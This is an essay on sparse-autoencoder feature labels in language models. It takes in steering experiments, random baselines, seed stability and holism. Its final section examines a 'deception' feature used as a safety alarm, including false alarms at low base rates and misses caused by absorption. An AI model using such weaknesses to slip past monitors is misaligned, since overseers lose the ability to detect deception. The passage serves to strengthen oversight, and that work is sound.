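Ronge and his co-authors examined features from autoencoders for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features, and another language model had generated the features' labels. They also steered Llama by strengthening or suppressing features while it generated text.

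Some labels described their features well. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. But a feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Given a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally continued with "coffin", but when the researchers suppressed the feature, it used words like "casket".

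The steering result counts against the reply that this feature merely uses the letters to detect coffee, as the frog uses size and movement to detect flies. On that view, the feature's activations on "coffin" would be errors. But if the network had mistaken the coffin for coffee, suppressing the feature should have removed a confusion about coffee. Instead, it removed a word and left the subject of the sentence unchanged, as we would expect if the label should have been "coff".

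A less clear case is a feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", which also fired on "exposure" in a passage about photography. When the researchers suppressed it, the model avoided the word in a sentence about cameras and stopped recommending protective glasses in a sentence about chemistry. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the feature combines several concepts, the label is wrong, or the steering failed. If the feature responds to both the word "exposure" and danger, there may be no short label that fits it.

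They also tested whether labels distinguish similar features. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee or cafés. The researchers chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for the one about café culture, and measured how strongly all five features responded. Only two of the five sets of terms got their strongest response from the intended feature. The feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fired on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone. Another feature, labelled as about climate change, fired on more than 96 per cent of all tokens, the words and word fragments the model processes.

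The researchers chose these examples themselves and don't claim they are representative. The study therefore shows that a plausible label can be wrong in ways that are easy to find, but not how often this happens.

### What activates a feature and what it does

A label can predict what makes a feature fire or what the feature contributes to the output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, calls these input-oriented and output-oriented descriptions and treats both as hypotheses. It counts a label as weakly supported if the only evidence is a selection of passages on which the feature fires. The evidence is stronger if the label predicts the feature's activity on unseen passages, and stronger still if the label holds up on hard negatives and distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

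The two kinds of description can conflict. Ronge and his co-authors strengthened a feature labelled as being about pigeons and "airborne topics" and asked for an example of a bird. At three strengths, the model changed its answer from a hummingbird to an American robin. They also cite a finding by Anthropic's researchers that how strongly a feature fires predicts its effect on the output much less well than an estimate based on the feature's connection to that output.

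This matters because theories of content disagree about what determines a state's correctness conditions. Neander looks to what the state responds to, and Millikan to what the rest of the system does with it. Someone who reads an automatic label as a correctness condition in effect sides with Neander but drops her requirement that responding to the property be the state's function.

An autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, so if researchers test a feature's effect on output by replacing the original vector with an edited reconstruction, any change in the output may be due to reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend changing the original vector only by the difference that the edit makes. For example, to change the value of a feature with direction d from 5 to 0, researchers subtract 5d from the original vector.

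Even a careful edit can succeed for the wrong reason. The survey describes a case in which researchers edited a direction made up of two parts, one that correlated with a concept but had no connection to the output, and another that could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit changed the model's answer by carrying a signal from the first part to the second, a route that the unedited model didn't use. The direction's activity and effects both fitted the concept, even though the model hadn't been using the direction to represent it.

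### Random features with good labels

If a high label score were evidence that researchers had found what a network represents, untrained features should score badly. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which either the feature directions or the encoder settings that decide when features fire stayed at their random starting values. In a third version, the directions could move only within about 37 degrees of where they started.

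The restricted autoencoders did almost as well as the ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for labels and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether a few features can identify a concept. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of making targeted changes to the model's answers.

The same researchers also made artificial data by mixing about 20 directions at a time, from a known list of 3,200, into vectors of 100 numbers. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder to recover the list. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be true in real models, all four kinds captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from features that are mostly not the ones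 that produced them.

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random ones and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. They scored labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in the smallest. In a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, label scores fell almost to chance.

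The control suggests why random models do well. If "coffee" always enters a network as the same vector, even random layers will transform it consistently, so an autoencoder can find a direction that responds to it. The label "the word 'coffee'" may then be an excellent summary of when the feature fires. But on a theory that derives content from training, a random network's states represent nothing, so the label can't state a correctness condition. The label's score is the same whether we read it as a summary or as a correctness condition.

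These results don't show that trained and random networks have the same features. Features in random networks tended to fire on just one or a few tokens at every layer, while those in trained networks fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if they had become more abstract. An earlier study of chess models also found much more meaningful structure with trained weights than with random ones. So a label like "regret", which covers many words, is better evidence of learning than a label that names one word, even if both have the same score.

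### Features that depend on the random seed

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. If a feature appears with one seed but not another, it is harder to believe that its label describes something in the network. An earlier study of Llama 3 8B found that autoencoders trained with different seeds shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 features on the smallest Pythia model, with three random seeds and the same data. They counted a feature as stable if both of the other autoencoders had a feature pointing in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) With 64 features active at a time,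 64.2 per cent were stable, compared with 55.7 per cent with 128 active and 3.4 per cent with 256. Many features hardly ever fired in the 256 setting, but even among the rest only about 16 per cent were stable.

Matched features usually fired on the same tokens. Their median correlation was 0.90 in the first two groups, while the median correlation between a feature and its second-best match was no more than 0.03. Features with close neighbours recurred more often than isolated features, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be the most stable. They suggest that crowded regions may correspond to important concepts, while isolated features may be accidents of the starting point.

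A stable feature can still be mislabeled, since a feature for the letters "coff" could recur with every seed under the label "coffee". There may also be something to label when features are unstable. Hu and colleagues cite work in which individual features changed with the seed while the larger subspaces containing them stayed much the same. The vehicle of a content might then be a group of directions that each autoencoder divides differently. A label for one of those directions would have exceptions because it would describe only part of the vehicle.

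### How far causal evidence lets a label generalise

Even if the coffee feature passes every test on the 71,240 passages, its label may not hold for passages of other kinds. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that whether it does depends on the kind of evidence behind the label. They distinguish associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened in a particular case. An automatic label rests on an association, because it predicts when the feature fires. Steering adds an intervention and shows that researchers can use the feature to control something. Neither kind of evidence establishes the counterfactual claim that the model called a drink coffee because this feature misfired on this passage.

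They add that evidence can only separate properties that vary independently. If every coffee passage in the data is also set in a café, the feature may stand for coffee or for cafés, and we can't tell which from any score on those passages. More passages of the same kind won't help. Researchers need passages about coffee on a mountain and tea in a café. This practical version of the disjunction problem explains why a label can work for years and then fail in new surroundings.

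In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could interpret about half of them as stronger than the evidence supported. The interpretation depends largely on how one understands verbs such as "encodes", and they attribute the problem more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings.

Some interpretability researchers prefer to judge a method pragmatically, by whether it succeeds at well-chosen tasks. Joshi and her co-authors reply that success on one task is informative about another only if it rules out explanations that would fit the first task but fail on the second. This seems right for anyone who wants to rely on a label in conditions they haven't tested. A pragmatist who keeps testing the label as conditions change doesn't need to rule out as many explanations, but she is then treating the label as a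 summary that she updates.

### Whether features undermine holism

Features also matter to a dispute over holism about language models. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod 2026) defends a holist account of how these models capture the meanings of words, without claiming that human language works the same way. A model represents words as vectors, and words with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. On Grindrod's account, the meaning a model captures for a word depends on which words are its neighbours, not on its exact position, so two models with different vectors can capture the same meanings.

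Sparse autoencoders suggest a rival account, on which meanings are made of parts. The vector for "king" might be a sum of features for being male, royal and a leader, and its distance from "queen" would then follow from those parts. The simplest argument for this view is that autoencoders reconstruct activations by adding features, so the features must be parts of what the activations mean.

Grindrod replies with an analogy in which someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten strips. Many strips will be interchangeable, so a small stock of them would be enough to rebuild the words, but the strips aren't parts of the words' meanings.

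Labels seem to make features better candidates than strips of paper, so Grindrod looks at what the features are like. In one small autoencoder, four features were noticeably active for the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*. They concerned forms of "grow", the ending "-ing", words that lead up to "me" or "myself", and verbs involving the body. The feature for forms of "grow" already contains most of the word's meaning, so it isn't a simpler part that could be used to build that meaning.

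Larger autoencoders don't seem to get closer to basic meanings. An autoencoder with room for only five features might have one each for circles, squares, red, blue and green. With room for six, it could have one for each combination, such as red circles or blue squares. This would lower the sparsity penalty, because only one feature would have to fire for each coloured shape instead of two. The penalty can also cause absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases from a general one. If an autoencoder has a feature for the name "Lily", its feature for women's names may stop firing on "Lily".

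Grindrod concludes that features are not the basic parts of word meanings. He thinks a holist can treat them as further items in the network of similarities, alongside words, provided they are countable. Countability is a problem because there is always a third direction between any two. He answers that most of these directions mean nothing. For example, we wouldn't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between one for salt and one for air conditioning.

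His case against building meanings from features is convincing, and the results on seeds strengthen it, since the parts of a word's meaning shouldn't depend on how someone initialised an autoencoder. But those results also create a difficulty for his own proposal, because if different seeds give different features, a holist has to say which features belong in the network as well as how many there are. Some of his evidence also comes from labels, and he found that the automatic label for the fourth "growing" feature didn't match the passages where that feature fired most strongly.

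### Which exceptions have independent explanations

Absorption shows how a label can have exceptions and still meet Pietroski and Rey's condition that whatever explains an exception must also explain something else. If a feature labelled "women's names" doesn't fire on "Lily" because a second feature fires on that name instead, the second feature explains the exception. The second feature also explains other things, such as what the model does when researchers suppress that feature. So the label "women's names" can still help explain why the first feature fires on "Emma".

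We can apply the same condition to the 70 passages where the coffee feature fires without coffee. Suppose 25 of them describe a steaming mug and a roasted smell before revealing that the drink is barley tea. If the model also predicts "espresso" as the next word in these passages, the misleading description explains both the firing and the prediction. These exceptions support the view that the feature stands for coffee and the network was wrong.

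Suppose another 28 are about coffins. The letters "coff" explain why the feature fires, and they might also explain why the model writes "casket" when researchers suppress the feature. This meets the condition, but it doesn't support the label, because the letters may also explain most of the 930 successes. By contrast, the ice in a frozen lock explains why the key failed but not why it works in summer. Researchers could check the label with coffee passages that don't contain those letters. If the feature doesn't fire on them, the label should be "coff". If it fires on them and on the barley tea, it responds to both the letters and the topic, and neither label fits exactly.

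The last 17 passages have nothing obvious in common. The coffee feature might fire on them because of interference, in which activity along one direction adds to activity along another that overlaps with it. For example, if the coffee direction has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with a direction for legal contracts, a contract passage with a strength of 10 along the contract direction adds 2 along the coffee direction. That could be enough to make the coffee feature fire. This explanation can be tested, because it predicts that other passages with strong contract activity will also make the feature fire. Without such evidence, calling the 17 passages noise would explain nothing, and it would be better to report that the label fails on them for unknown reasons.

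A label that fails the condition can still be useful for prediction, since 93 per cent of the passages on which the feature fires are about coffee, whatever explains the other 7 per cent. But that figure doesn't justify the claim that the model mentioned espresso because it represented the passage as being about coffee.

### Monitoring a model by its labelled features

Suppose a developer wants an alarm whenever a feature labelled "deception" fires, and the feature has the same error rates as the coffee feature. In the test sample, it fires on 930 of 1,240 deceptive outputs (75 per cent) and 70 of 70,000 honest ones (0.1 per cent), so 93 per cent of the alarms are right. If only 100 of the next million outputs are deceptive, the feature will catch about 75 of them but also fire on about 1,000 honest outputs. Only about 7 per cent of the alarms will then be right, although neither the feature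 nor its label has changed.

The developer might accept this if checking an alarm takes little effort, but the missed cases are more worrying. Because of absorption, a general deception feature may fail to fire on a kind of deception that has its own feature. Lamsiyah and her co-authors warn in their survey that when a feature doesn't fire, the information may still be present in the network. The developer should therefore test the alarm on known examples of each kind of deception she cares about, as well as read the passages that set it off. If she retrains the autoencoder with a new seed, she has to repeat the tests, because a feature with the same label may behave differently.

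She should also compare the feature with simpler tools. The survey recommends starting with a probe when the target is known in advance, and trying directions taken directly from the activations when the goal is to control a model's output. In one benchmark on making a model answer in a chosen language, such directions scored 84.5 and autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may account for some of the gap. Autoencoders have a clearer advantage when researchers don't yet know what to look for.

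Ronge and his co-authors go further and suggest that safety work should focus less on what features represent and more on whether we can predict the effects of manipulating them. They compare this to approving a drug based on trials without fully understanding how it works. The comparison supports using a well-tested alarm even if nobody knows its feature's correctness condition. But a drug trial is informative about future patients who resemble those in the trial, and developers often want an alarm for situations that don't resemble their tests. They then need some reason to expect the label to hold in those situations, such as knowing why it failed when it did.

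If the "deception" feature fires, the developer has a reason to read the output. But to conclude that the model represented its own statement as deceptive, she would need evidence that the feature stands for the model's deceiving someone, rather than for the topic of deception. A feature that stood for the topic would fire just as readily on an honest summary of *Othello*.
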